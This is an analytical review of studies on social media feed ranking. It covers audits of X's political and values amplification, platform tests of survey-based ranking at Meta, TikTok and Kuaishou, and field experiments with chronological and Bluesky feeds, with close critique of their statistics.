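Unlike Facebook's algorithm, Twitter's showed most participants more tweets from the other political side than they saw in a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, largely in place of moderate tweets. For left-leaning users, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 16% in the algorithm's. The moderate share fell from 43% to 34%, and the left-leaning share hardly changed. For the much smaller group of right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of political tweets in both feeds.

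Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism is partly deliberate. Many people would be ashamed to prefer posts by their own race but see nothing wrong with avoiding the other party. On this view, a feed that follows reflective preferences should reduce racial favouritism and strengthen political favouritism. People may also find political favouritism easier to admit in a survey.

The posts also differ. A photo of a friend's baby has nothing to do with the friend's religion, but a political opponent's tweet is often about what divides the two sides, and sometimes it is an attack. Users who reject an attack may be objecting to the insult rather than the group. The simulation is partly consistent with this reading, since attacks on the reader's side were among the first tweets removed.

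A third difference is what engagement means on each platform. Engagement on Facebook may largely reflect close friendships within a group, whereas Twitter users may reply to opponents to argue with them. A ranker that learns from engagement would then show users more posts from friends on Facebook and more from opponents on Twitter.

Neither audit tested how users respond to non-political posts by political opponents, which could help to decide between these explanations. If Democrats deliberately favour their own side, they should turn down a Republican's gardening photo as well as a Republican's tweet about immigration. If they object only to insults, they should accept the photo.

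The conflict weakens a simple version of claim 2, in which engagement diverges from stated preference because people favour their own group when they act hastily. Among left-leaning Twitter users, engagement-based ranking showed more posts from the other group, and ranking by the users' considered answers reversed that increase.

### Values in the feeds of 715 users

Epstein and colleagues measured amplification only among posts from accounts the user followed, which removed one complication of the earlier audit. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed and algorithmic "For You" feed. Participants also reported their own values on Schwartz's list of 19, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also used. A language model trained on human judgements scored how strongly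 each post expressed each value.

The researchers then estimated whether a followed account's post was more likely to reach the For You feed if it expressed a given value. Posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition were the most likely to reach it, while those about caring for others, being dependable, showing concern for distant people and protecting nature were the least likely.

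To compare this with what people care about, the researchers used rank correlations, which are −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For example, if a user ranks five values in the order caring, nature, achievement, tradition, rules, and the algorithm amplifies them in the order rules, nature, caring, tradition, achievement, the rank correlation is −0.2.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, and equally well for Democrats and Republicans. Amplification had a weak negative correlation with users' values, averaging −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch appears reliable among Democrats and is close to zero among Republicans.

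The average correlation was −0.15, but the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 across users. If the correlations followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of users had a positive one.

It is unclear how much this mismatch depends on the individual user. The paper appears to compare everyone's values with the same set of 19 amplification estimates, calculated from all users' feeds together. If so, the result describes a general tilt in X's ranking towards tradition and rules and away from caring. Democrats would then appear more misaligned than Republicans if they cared less about tradition, even if the ranker had learned nothing from their individual behaviour.

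A post can also clash with a user's values without being unwanted. A user who ranks tradition low may enjoy pictures of a village wedding, and one who ranks caring high may need to read about crime in her street. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet directly, which is a better measure of stated preference, although it covers only the tweets shown to the participant. The participants in the values study didn't feel the mismatch strongly themselves. The values they thought the algorithm promoted had a weak positive correlation with their own among Republicans (0.16) and almost none among Democrats (0.03).

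The near-zero correlation that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found is compatible with this result because it concerned the order of posts that X had already selected. A ranker can show fewer posts that express certain values without ordering the posts it does show by those values. Milli and colleagues likewise found no reliable difference in ratings between the first and tenth tweets in the algorithm's feed.

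The two audits found similar political differences. In 2023, the algorithm showed left-leaning users more content from the other side but didn't change how much right-leaning users saw. In 2024, the values it amplified clashed far more with Democrats' values than with Republicans'. Since the audits used very different methods, this is fairly good evidence that X's ranking departed further from what left-leaning users wanted than from what right-leaning users wanted. The cause could be left-leaning users' behaviour or a rightward tilt in what the platform promotes.

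### Likes, reposts and replies

The accounts people followed matched their values, so Epstein and colleagues checked whether the mismatch came from how people engaged. The extension recorded likes, reposts and replies for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. The table shows the average correlation between people's own values and the values in each set of posts.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
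| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Amplification by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Reposts matched people's values best, probably because sharing a post with followers usually signals approval. Likes came next. Replies had almost no relation to values in either party, though the relation was slightly negative for Democrats.

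This order doesn't follow effort, since reposts take more effort than likes and less than replies, yet they best matched what users said. The action's meaning to the person seems to matter more. People rarely repost something to object to it without adding a comment, but a reply can be praise or abuse, and a ranker that predicts only whether someone will reply treats both alike.

Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to a post that offends her, the ranker predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and it shows her more of them. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded interactions, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Republicans, who saw posts closer to their own values, would be less exposed to the loop.

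The evidence for this loop is thin. The extension logged 31,536 post views by 1,023 people, but the engagement analysis covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. A few argumentative people could shift the averages a lot.

These figures also don't fully account for the effect they are meant to explain. If replies are 6.8% of actions and each counts 27 times as much as a like, they carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Weighting the Democrats' −0.07 for replies and 0.25 for likes accordingly gives an average of about 0.04, well short of −0.23. Correlations don't strictly average like this, and a feedback loop could build up over months. Still, the calculation suggests that something besides users' own replies pushed the feed away from their values. The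 weights may also have changed between the 2023 publication and the fieldwork.

One possible explanation is other users' behaviour. Epstein and colleagues also examined the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received across the platform. The values in widely engaging posts matched participants' own values less well than those in posts they personally liked or reposted, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that learns partly from general popularity would therefore match Democrats' values less well, even if Democrats never argued with other users.

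Accounts for a general audience make the explanation sound more settled than the paper does, which calls for a causal test with more data. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, members of the research team call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun" and report that the mismatch is more than four times as great for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is close to zero and changes sign in the replication. Stanford HAI reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which make up most engagement, went mainly to posts that fitted people's values.

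### X's changes to the reply weight

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, made his statement about the reply predictor in response to this study. According to 404 Media, he said of the old preference for replies that "this is no longer true" and pointed to the boost for friends' posts.

His response concerns the current algorithm and doesn't dispute what the researchers found in 2024. It supports part of their explanation, since he said the company had been aware of the effect of angry replies. His position gave him access to far better data than 65 replies, but he gave no figures or definition that would let an outsider check the fall in ragebait he reported.

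Boosting friends' posts only works around the problem of angry replies. People probably argue less bitterly with friends than with strangers, so predicted replies to friends are a safer signal. But the ranker still doesn't distinguish furious replies from warm ones, which a model that read their text could do.

X seems to have gone further since then. Mick's reading of the code in December 2026 is that X now labels posts that try to attract replies, and is meant to ignore predicted replies when ranking them. The public code lacks one switch, so he can't confirm that the rule is active. He also finds that a predicted tap on "not interested" subtracts nearly 79 times as much as a predicted like adds. That button is a form of stated preference, and its weight has risen several times since August. The 2023 and 2024 audits are therefore a poor guide to the current size of the mismatch.

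### Whether an angry reply is impulsive

An angry reply could be evidence for or against claim 2, that engagement diverges from stated preference because it is automatic. Which one depends on facts about the person replying that platforms don't usually record.

The newsletter essay *Don't Feed It*, a reaction to the study, gives a good example of impulsive engagement. Its writer had replied on Threads, another social network, to an anti-trans post about women's basketball, and says of the reply, "I knew better. I have known better for years." Typing it must have taken some effort, but the writer didn't endorse it afterwards.

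The cyclist who writes a careful rebuttal is the opposite case, because her reply is a considered objection. Ranking more jibes into her feed in response is as bad an error as the one made with the newsletter writer.

Some users may enjoy the argument and want more of it. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspected many people care about seeing diverse content and engaging across political lines, though he said he had no data on this. Such users might, on reflection, choose to see posts that clash with their values, in which case the ranker would be right to show them more.

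These three people would look the same in Epstein and colleagues' data, where each is a user who replied to a post that doesn't fit her values. Their observational study can show that such replies happen and how they differ from likes. It also made one explanation unlikely, that people follow accounts that clash with their values. But it can't show how much thought went into a reply, whether the person stands by it, or whether the reply caused the next unwelcome post to appear.

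Timing might hint at how much thought went into a reply, since one sent four seconds after a post appears is probably less considered than one that took five minutes. A more direct method would be to ask people the next day whether they are glad they replied and whether they want more posts like the one they answered. The second question matters more for ranking. If they don't want more such posts, the platform should stop counting the reply as interest, whether or not it was impulsive.

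Neither audit shows how often people reply to posts they don't want. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted each tweet but didn't record their replies, and Epstein and colleagues recorded replies but didn't ask about the posts. A study could measure this by combining the two methods. Testing the feedback loop would take an experiment in which a platform lowered the reply weight for a random half of its users and compared the two groups' feeds after a few weeks.

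## Platforms' own tests of survey-based ranking

Unlike outside auditors, platforms can change the ranking for a random group of users and measure the effect. Several have tested survey-based ranking in such experiments. They ask a few users about a video they have just seen, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions in ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were already using surveys this way.

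In most of the published tests, satisfaction and engagement both rose slightly when the feed followed users' survey answers. Claim 2 holds that engagement diverges from stated preference because engagement is automatic. If that were the whole explanation, satisfaction should have risen and engagement should have fallen.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Surveys interrupt people, so platforms show them rarely. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the survey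 provides little information about videos that people reject at once.

People who answer surveys also differ from people who don't. To adjust for this, TikTok uses a second model to predict how likely each user is to submit an answer, based partly on how many they have submitted before (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024, *USM*). The system then gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond.

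Suppose TikTok shows a survey 1,000 times to keen respondents and 1,000 times to reluctant ones. The keen group submits 40 answers, of which 30 are "I like it", and the reluctant group submits 10, of which 4 are "I like it". The raw share of likes is 34 out of 50, or 68%. If each answer is weighted by the inverse of its group's response rate, a keen answer has a weight of 25 and a reluctant one a weight of 100. The share of likes then falls to 57.5%, which is what TikTok would have found if both groups had answered equally often.

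The correction covers only differences that the model can detect. A person may answer surveys when she has paused to think and ignore them when she is scrolling automatically. Her answers would then come mostly from her reflective moments, and weights based on her past behaviour couldn't make up for the missing answers. Yu and colleagues add that some people may answer at random.

Companies then train a model to predict how any user would answer the survey about any video. Meta's model for Facebook Reels takes the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs, along with some new data. So survey-based ranking is partly a different way of combining engagement signals. The company learns which mix of predicted behaviours goes with a favourable answer, instead of choosing the weight on a like by hand.

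Finally, the platform adds the predicted answers to the ranking formula. TikTok's version is

final score = *w*₁ · *P*(answer 1) + … + *w*ₙ · *P*(answer *n*) + other scores

where the other scores include predicted likes and follows. Suppose these come to 0.50 for a clip of a car-park argument and 0.45 for a science video, and that the predicted probability of "I don't like it" is 0.3 for the clip and 0.1 for the science video. With a weight of −0.1 on that answer, the clip still ranks first, by 0.47 to 0.44. With a weight of −0.5, the science video wins by 0.40 to 0.35. Yu and colleagues don't give TikTok's weights, and Meta describes the boost from its own survey score only as "modest".

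The predictions are also rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in the actual answers.

### Meta's Reels test

In January 2026, Meta reported on its survey model for Reels, the short-video feed on Facebook. Meta asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. It collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for nonresponse.

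Meta first used the survey answers to check the rules of thumb it had relied on to infer people's interests. When the rules identified a video as a good match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. This rate, called precision, was 63.2% for the survey model.

Meta also gives each method's accuracy (the share of all predictions that were right) and recall (the share of true matches it found). Together, the three figures imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a good match, and they can be used to make a rough count per 1,000 videos.

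| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos predicted to match | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Of these, user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Matches the method missed | 215 | 133 |

Picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%, so the earlier rules were only somewhat more precise than chance. Their predictions were right 59.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 61% that would have come from predicting "no match" for every video.

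The rules did poorly, but this result doesn't measure how often the Reels feed itself went wrong. Meta doesn't explain what the rules were, and the feed already ranked videos with far more elaborate models. The survey model also had an advantage, because Meta had trained it on answers to the same question used in the test.

The live test is more informative. Meta ran A/B tests on more than 10 million users, comparing the ranking with and without the survey score. With the score, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. If these are relative changes and about 39% of ratings were high before, the share of high ratings rose to about 41%.

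Meta also reports better retention but doesn't give the size of the gain. It also omits margins of error, the length of the test and a definition of total engagement. Chance is unlikely to explain changes of this size among so many users, so the missing definition is a bigger problem than the missing margins of error. A 5.2% rise in likes and shares would mean something quite different from a 5.2% rise in viewing time.

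### Asking people whether they will be back

Another Meta team, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared a survey question about the future with two questions that platforms already use (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026). They collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| What the survey asked | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| How likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like this one | 63,708 |
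| How far the video matched the user's interests | 58,872 |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 |

Unlike Kuaishou's survey, these surveys could appear after any recommended video, including one the user had skipped. The researchers had first checked the wording of the return question in interviews with eight people.

Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, and at 0.58 with answers about interest. The 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70. Neither interval contains its estimate, so in each case the estimate, the interval or both were wrong. The version published at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, keeps the estimates and gives intervals of 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60. Intervals that wide would normally come from a few thousand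 pairs of averages, far fewer than the full samples.

Bakhshi and colleagues also conclude that answers to the return question are largely independent of engagement, because their mutual information with every engagement signal was below 0.15. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The answers and the signals could still be moderately related. For two quantities that follow bell curves, a mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the units. Rare actions such as shares also have low mutual information with almost everything, because most viewers of a video don't perform them.

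The researchers then tried to predict which users would come back the next day. A model that used 28 days of engagement history, same-day activity and other data was right 78.0% of the time. Adding a user's answer to the return question raised this to 83.0%. Adding an answer about interest (78.2%) or time well spent (78.0%) made no reliable difference.

A gain of five points from one answer about one video is surprisingly large, and it may reflect the user more than the video. Someone who opens the app every night will probably say she is likely to return, whatever she has just watched. The model already had her viewing history, but she also knows about tomorrow's exam or her plan to delete the app, which her history would not show.

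The other two questions produced no gain, and this result is more relevant to welfare. Whether people thought a video was worth their time didn't help predict whether they came back. One video is a small part of a day's viewing, so this is weak evidence about whole feeds, but it doesn't support using return visits as a sign of value. It also doesn't contradict the better retention in the Reels test, since a new ranking changes many of the videos a person sees.

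For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether a user would give a positive answer to the return question. A video received a fixed boost if the predicted probability was above 0.76, and a penalty that grew as the probability fell further below 0.38. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 60% of the videos below it would get negative answers. Leaving aside neutral answers, users would therefore have come back for about four in ten of the demoted videos.

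Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. If a typical user opens the app ten times a day, that is one extra visit in two weeks for every 24 users. Most of the other reported changes were larger. Likes rose by 0.17%, skips fell by 0.19%, reported content fell by 1.4%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%. The published table includes only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show how many other measures had no significant change.

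The preprint presents the return question as a guide to users' long-term interests, but the conference version states that a 14-day test can't establish effects on long-run value to users.

### Noise and impulse

The TikTok and Kuaishou tests had similar results, though most of the changes were smaller than those in Meta's Reels test.

| Test | Length | Survey answers | Engagement | Return visits |
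| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Reels | Not given | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total up 5.2% | Up, size not given |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Not reported | Likes up 0.17%, skips down 0.19% | Sessions up 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days | "Satisfied" up 0.5–0.9%, "dissatisfied" down 0.7–1.1% | Watch time up 0.5–0.6% | Seven-day measure up 0.04% |
| Yu and colleagues | Not given | "Inappropriate" down 2.1% | Dislikes down 2.6%, reports down 1.8% | Up 0.01%, from a refinement of the model |

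To see why a rise in engagement matters for claim 2, suppose a user leaves her phone on the kitchen counter while she answers the door, and a lawnmower review plays to the end. The platform records a complete view, but that record is noise, because she has no interest in lawnmowers and will skip the next review. In the case of the nurse who watches car-park arguments, the platform has predicted her behaviour correctly. She will watch the next clip to the end as well, and will again wish she hadn't.

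A simple way to write this is

engagement signal = endorsed value + automatic pull + noise

Enough data tends to cancel out noise, which differs from one view to the next, but more data would only help a platform measure automatic pull more exactly, because that pull is in the same direction every time.

Correcting the two errors should have different effects. If the platform replaces the lawnmower review with a video the user likes, her satisfaction and viewing time should both rise. If it replaces the nurse's car-park clip with a documentary, she may be more satisfied but will probably watch for less time, at least at first. When satisfaction and engagement rise together, the survey probably corrected some noise.

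Badly chosen weights would produce the same pattern. A formula that gives too much weight to comments can rank videos poorly even if every comment is deliberate and every prediction is exact. A survey model that learns a better mix of signals could then raise both engagement and satisfaction.

However, the published figures are averages, and average viewing can rise even when many of the videos replaced were impulsive choices. Suppose that in every 100 videos, the survey model replaces ten that were there because of noise and five that were there because of impulse. If replacing each of the ten adds 30 seconds of viewing and replacing each of the five loses 20, total viewing rises by 200 seconds, even though impulse accounted for a third of the videos replaced. The live tests therefore give fairly good evidence that impulse doesn't explain the whole gap, but they don't show how much of it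 impulse does explain.

Engagement may have risen for reasons other than the survey answers. Meta's survey model added new inputs as well as a new prediction target, and Kuaishou's added new components to the ranker. These additions could have improved the ranking without the survey answers. A stricter test would give a third group a ranker with the same additions, trained to predict likes instead of survey answers, but neither company reports such a test.

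*DrEM* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of noise. It tested a ranking method that allows for errors in predicted behaviour and needs no new survey answers. In a seven-day test on a short-video platform, the method raised time in the app by about 0.12% and a seven-day retention measure by 0.017%, compared with a ranker that hadn't learned from questionnaires. The retention gain is a little under half of what Li and colleagues found when they added survey answers, though the two experiments were separate. Comments and follows rose most, by 1.2% to 1.4%. These actions are rare and hard to predict, so we would expect them to gain most if noise had been distorting the ranking.

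The method in *DrEM* still raised retention by 0.020% when added to Li and colleagues' survey-trained ranker, so survey answers had evidently not removed all the noise. But *DrEM* deals with errors in predicting behaviour, and a platform could predict perfectly what a user will watch without learning whether the user endorses it.

### Effects that take months to appear

Correcting for impulse might reduce engagement at first and raise it later, as people find the feed more worthwhile. A test of one or two weeks would record only the initial drop. The 2024 workshop review describes two longer tests that fit this pattern, although they used measures of quality rather than surveys.

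Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without many of its usual penalties for low-quality posts, the most important being those for clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above a comparison group's.

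These results are the best signs in the platforms' own tests that some engagement works against what users want, but they may not be signs of impulse. A misleading headline can fool someone who thinks carefully before clicking, and she may gradually stop using the platform because she is tired of being misled.

Ravi Iyer, who spent over four years at Meta, says it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to show (interview in Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*). If so, companies will tend to adopt changes that correct for noise but miss those that correct for impulse.

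However, long-run evidence suggests that engagement-based ranking as a whole increases platform use. Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and report that these users spend less time on the platform and return less often. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Twitter began a similar test in 2016, and its chronological group later saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. A 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found that users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms.

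These comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement signals, because the normal feeds also included quality scores and many other adjustments, and the chronological feeds usually had some filtering. The public figures mostly measure time spent or posts seen, and the evidence on return visits comes largely from what the workshop's participants reported. Still, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that makes its content too moreish loses its users altogether. Mainstream feeds don't seem to have reached that point, either because they are worth using or because the habit is strong enough to keep people there.

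### What companies ship and publish

Retention also influences which survey results the public sees. Cunningham writes that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in it. Companies are therefore likely to launch survey models that raise retention and have good reason to publish those results, but the public may never learn about models that lower it.

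One such case became public because somebody showed the results to reporters. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe an experiment in which Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. The company trained a model to predict which posts users would rate that way and demoted them. People then saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in place but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman told the reporters that the company never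 changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

In this case, following users' answers did reduce use, as we would expect from claim 2. But the question was about the world, not the user. Someone can enjoy a partisan post, endorse her own decision to read it and still think the world would be better without it. Cunningham makes the related point that clickbait and spam tend to drive people away eventually, so a company can profit by removing them, whereas partisan posts and nudity tend to bring people back.

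Participants in the 2024 workshop said that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but that others had models whose predictions didn't. They said the result depended on how the survey question was worded and how retention was defined. The review found no clear public evidence either way at the time. The Meta and Kuaishou papers have since provided some, all of it favourable. The published gains are small, so if companies tried many questions and published only the successes, the true average effect on retention could easily be zero.

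Selective publication is a less convincing explanation for the rise in engagement. The main results of the Kuaishou test were similar in two separate parts of the app, and Meta's test was very large. Publishing only successful tests could exaggerate how often survey-based ranking raises engagement, but it couldn't easily produce these results if there were no real effect. Even a few real cases are enough to show that users' survey answers and their engagement don't always conflict.

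### Interest, return and regret

In the four published tests, platforms asked people whether a video matched their interests, whether they were satisfied with it, whether they liked it or found it inappropriate, and whether they would come back for more. None of these questions is a good way to tell whether someone watched on impulse. People who watch clips on impulse could truthfully say that the clips match their interests, that they were satisfied with each one and that they will be back tomorrow. A ranker trained on those answers would show them more clips like these.

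The way researchers check their questions makes this more likely. Li and colleagues treat their survey as valid partly because people who answered "satisfied" had engaged more than usual with the video, and people who answered "dissatisfied" had engaged less. This is useful evidence that engagement and satisfaction usually agree. But a question about regret might fail the same check because it identified videos that people watched to the end and wished they hadn't. Meta's return question has a similar problem, because the main argument for using it is that it predicts behaviour.

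Wording also affects how well surveys distinguish between items. Workshop participants said that people give nearly everything a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room to separate acceptable videos from excellent ones. Still, when companies ask, people do report some conflict between what they engage with and what they like. The workshop review quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

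Surveys about users' lives more broadly have rarely detected an effect of ranking. When Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" formula in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the recent changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. Critics blame the formula for rewarding provocative posts, so either it harmed individual users less than they suppose or the survey was not sensitive enough to detect the harm.

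Questions about regret would be more specific. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines value to users by their deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It proposes that outsiders check whether platforms serve those preferences by surveying users about regret and loss of self-control. A company could also survey a random sample of users from both groups in its next ranking test, asking a day later whether they were glad of the time they spent. Suppose the group with survey-based ranking watched more. If it also regretted less, the old feed's main problem was probably noise or poor weighting. If it regretted just as much of what it watched, the survey model would mainly have made the feed better at holding people's attention.

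## Field experiments that change people's feeds

Companies' tests of survey-based ranking tracked a few behaviours and the answers to one or two survey questions, often for two weeks or less. Independent researchers have run longer experiments on live platforms and asked people about anger, enjoyment and life satisfaction. Some worked with Meta, some paid people to change a setting on X, and some built their own feeds on Bluesky. Others used browser extensions, which can hide, move or add posts as a web page loads.

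In these experiments, researchers showed posts in chronological order, hid rude ones, limited the most extreme accounts, or added posts that they thought would do some good. None of them ranked a feed by its user's stated preferences, so the experiments can't directly test claim 4, that users would be better off if feeds followed what they endorse. They do test a related assumption, that people will be happier once their feeds contain less of what engagement-based ranking selects.

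### Switching to a chronological feed

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave some users a reverse-chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The sample included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

The chronological feed reduced time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the average participant with the normal feed spent 73% more time a day than the average US user, presumably because heavy users were more likely to see the invitation. With the chronological feed, the figure was 37%, so time fell from 173% to 137% of the average US user's, a drop of about 21%. Prithvi Iyer's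 *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) gives the fall as 73%, which seems to be a misreading of the same figures.

Some of the lost time went to other apps. Iyer's primer reports that, over the whole study, people with the chronological feed spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (a 20% increase). Both apps rely on engagement-based ranking, so people who found a chronological feed dull may have moved to another engagement-based feed. As in Anwar and colleagues' model, the effect on users' welfare depends on what they do instead.

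The fall in use under the chronological feed could mean that people saw fewer posts they valued, or that they found it easier to stop. Likes and comments also fell, but they are engagement signals too, so they don't help us choose between these explanations. On Facebook, the chronological feed also contained 43% less uncivil content but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources.

Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, conclude that the chronological feed made users like their content less. (This Iyer is Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, not the author of the primer.) The experiment's main survey outcomes were political attitudes and knowledge, so the evidence for that conclusion is mostly behavioural. Their criticism of the comparison is stronger. They point out that a chronological feed can include every post from every page and group a user has joined, with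 no penalty for accounts that post constantly. A chronological feed of friends' own posts might perform very differently.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison on X in the summer of 2023, but also took into account which feed people had used before. For a small payment, participants agreed to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological feed.

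The table compares people who switched with people who kept the feed they already had. All the outcomes come from surveys.

| | Switched to the algorithm | Switched to the chronological feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | Up 0.14 SD | Down 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Share using X at least as much as before | Up 5.2 points | Down 1.6 points, not significant |
| Low well-being | Up 0.03 SD, not significant | Up 0.01 SD, not significant |

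Turning the algorithm on seems to have had a larger effect on engagement than turning it off, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could be the same size.

The people who started on the chronological feed are especially relevant to endorsed choice, because using that feed on X requires an active decision. When the researchers gave them the algorithmic feed, they used X more than similar people who kept the chronological one. This could mean that they gave in to temptation despite a deliberate choice, though their well-being did not detectably fall. They may also have chosen the chronological feed for a practical reason, since they were somewhat more likely to use X for hard news, and some may have found that they liked the algorithm.

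The well-being results are fairly precise for people who gave up the algorithm. The published estimate and its p-value imply that their well-being is unlikely to have improved by more than about 0.03 SD. For people who gained the algorithm, well-being could have fallen by up to about 0.1 SD. The well-being questions were about life in general, and none of the study's seven combined outcomes was a rating of the feed, so people could have liked one feed better without the study detecting it.

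### Whose engagement the feed follows

Brady and colleagues had more control over the ranking because Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds. In an experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026, they randomly assigned about 2,000 American Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, and another was reverse-chronological. The researchers designed the third, which they called "diversified extremity", to limit the influence of extreme and very prolific posters.

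Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that engagement-based ranking amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage. Nearly a quarter of Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feeds had about the same share, a 57% increase would have raised it from about 24 posts in 100 to about 38.

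Participants with the engagement-based feed did not differ significantly from the others in how they posted, liked or shared, and Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with the divisive or toxic posts. A small group of very active users produced most of the engagement with extreme content, and the ranking spread that content to everyone else.

This mechanism differs from the one critics usually describe, in which a user can't resist outrage and the ranker shows her more of it because she responds. Suppose 100 people see a post attacking cyclists. Five reply furiously and 95 scroll past. A ranker that relies on total replies will show similar posts to all 100, including the 95 who weren't interested. Claim 3, that rankers amplify automatic behaviour, could then be true for the five, but the other 95 would be seeing those posts because of other people's replies. Epstein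 and colleagues' data on popular posts were also consistent with this mechanism.

A commercial ranker with years of data on each person should be better at telling the 95 from the five, so Brady and colleagues' feed may exaggerate the problem. The participants may also have been more interested in the outrage than their likes suggest. Posting, liking and sharing all require an action, so those measures miss people who look at an argument without responding. The results therefore don't rule out that outrage draws attention automatically.

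After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. The engagement-based feed is therefore harder to describe as a guilty pleasure than the "actual" articles in Khambatta and colleagues' study, which participants enjoyed more than the "ideal" ones.

It's less clear what made the diversified feed more enjoyable. Northwestern University says the feed's design also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says the algorithm made no judgements about content and only reduced the influence of certain accounts. People may have enjoyed the feed because it showed them fewer toxic posts, if the university's description is right, but if Kellogg's is right, it may have been enough to stop a few accounts from dominating.

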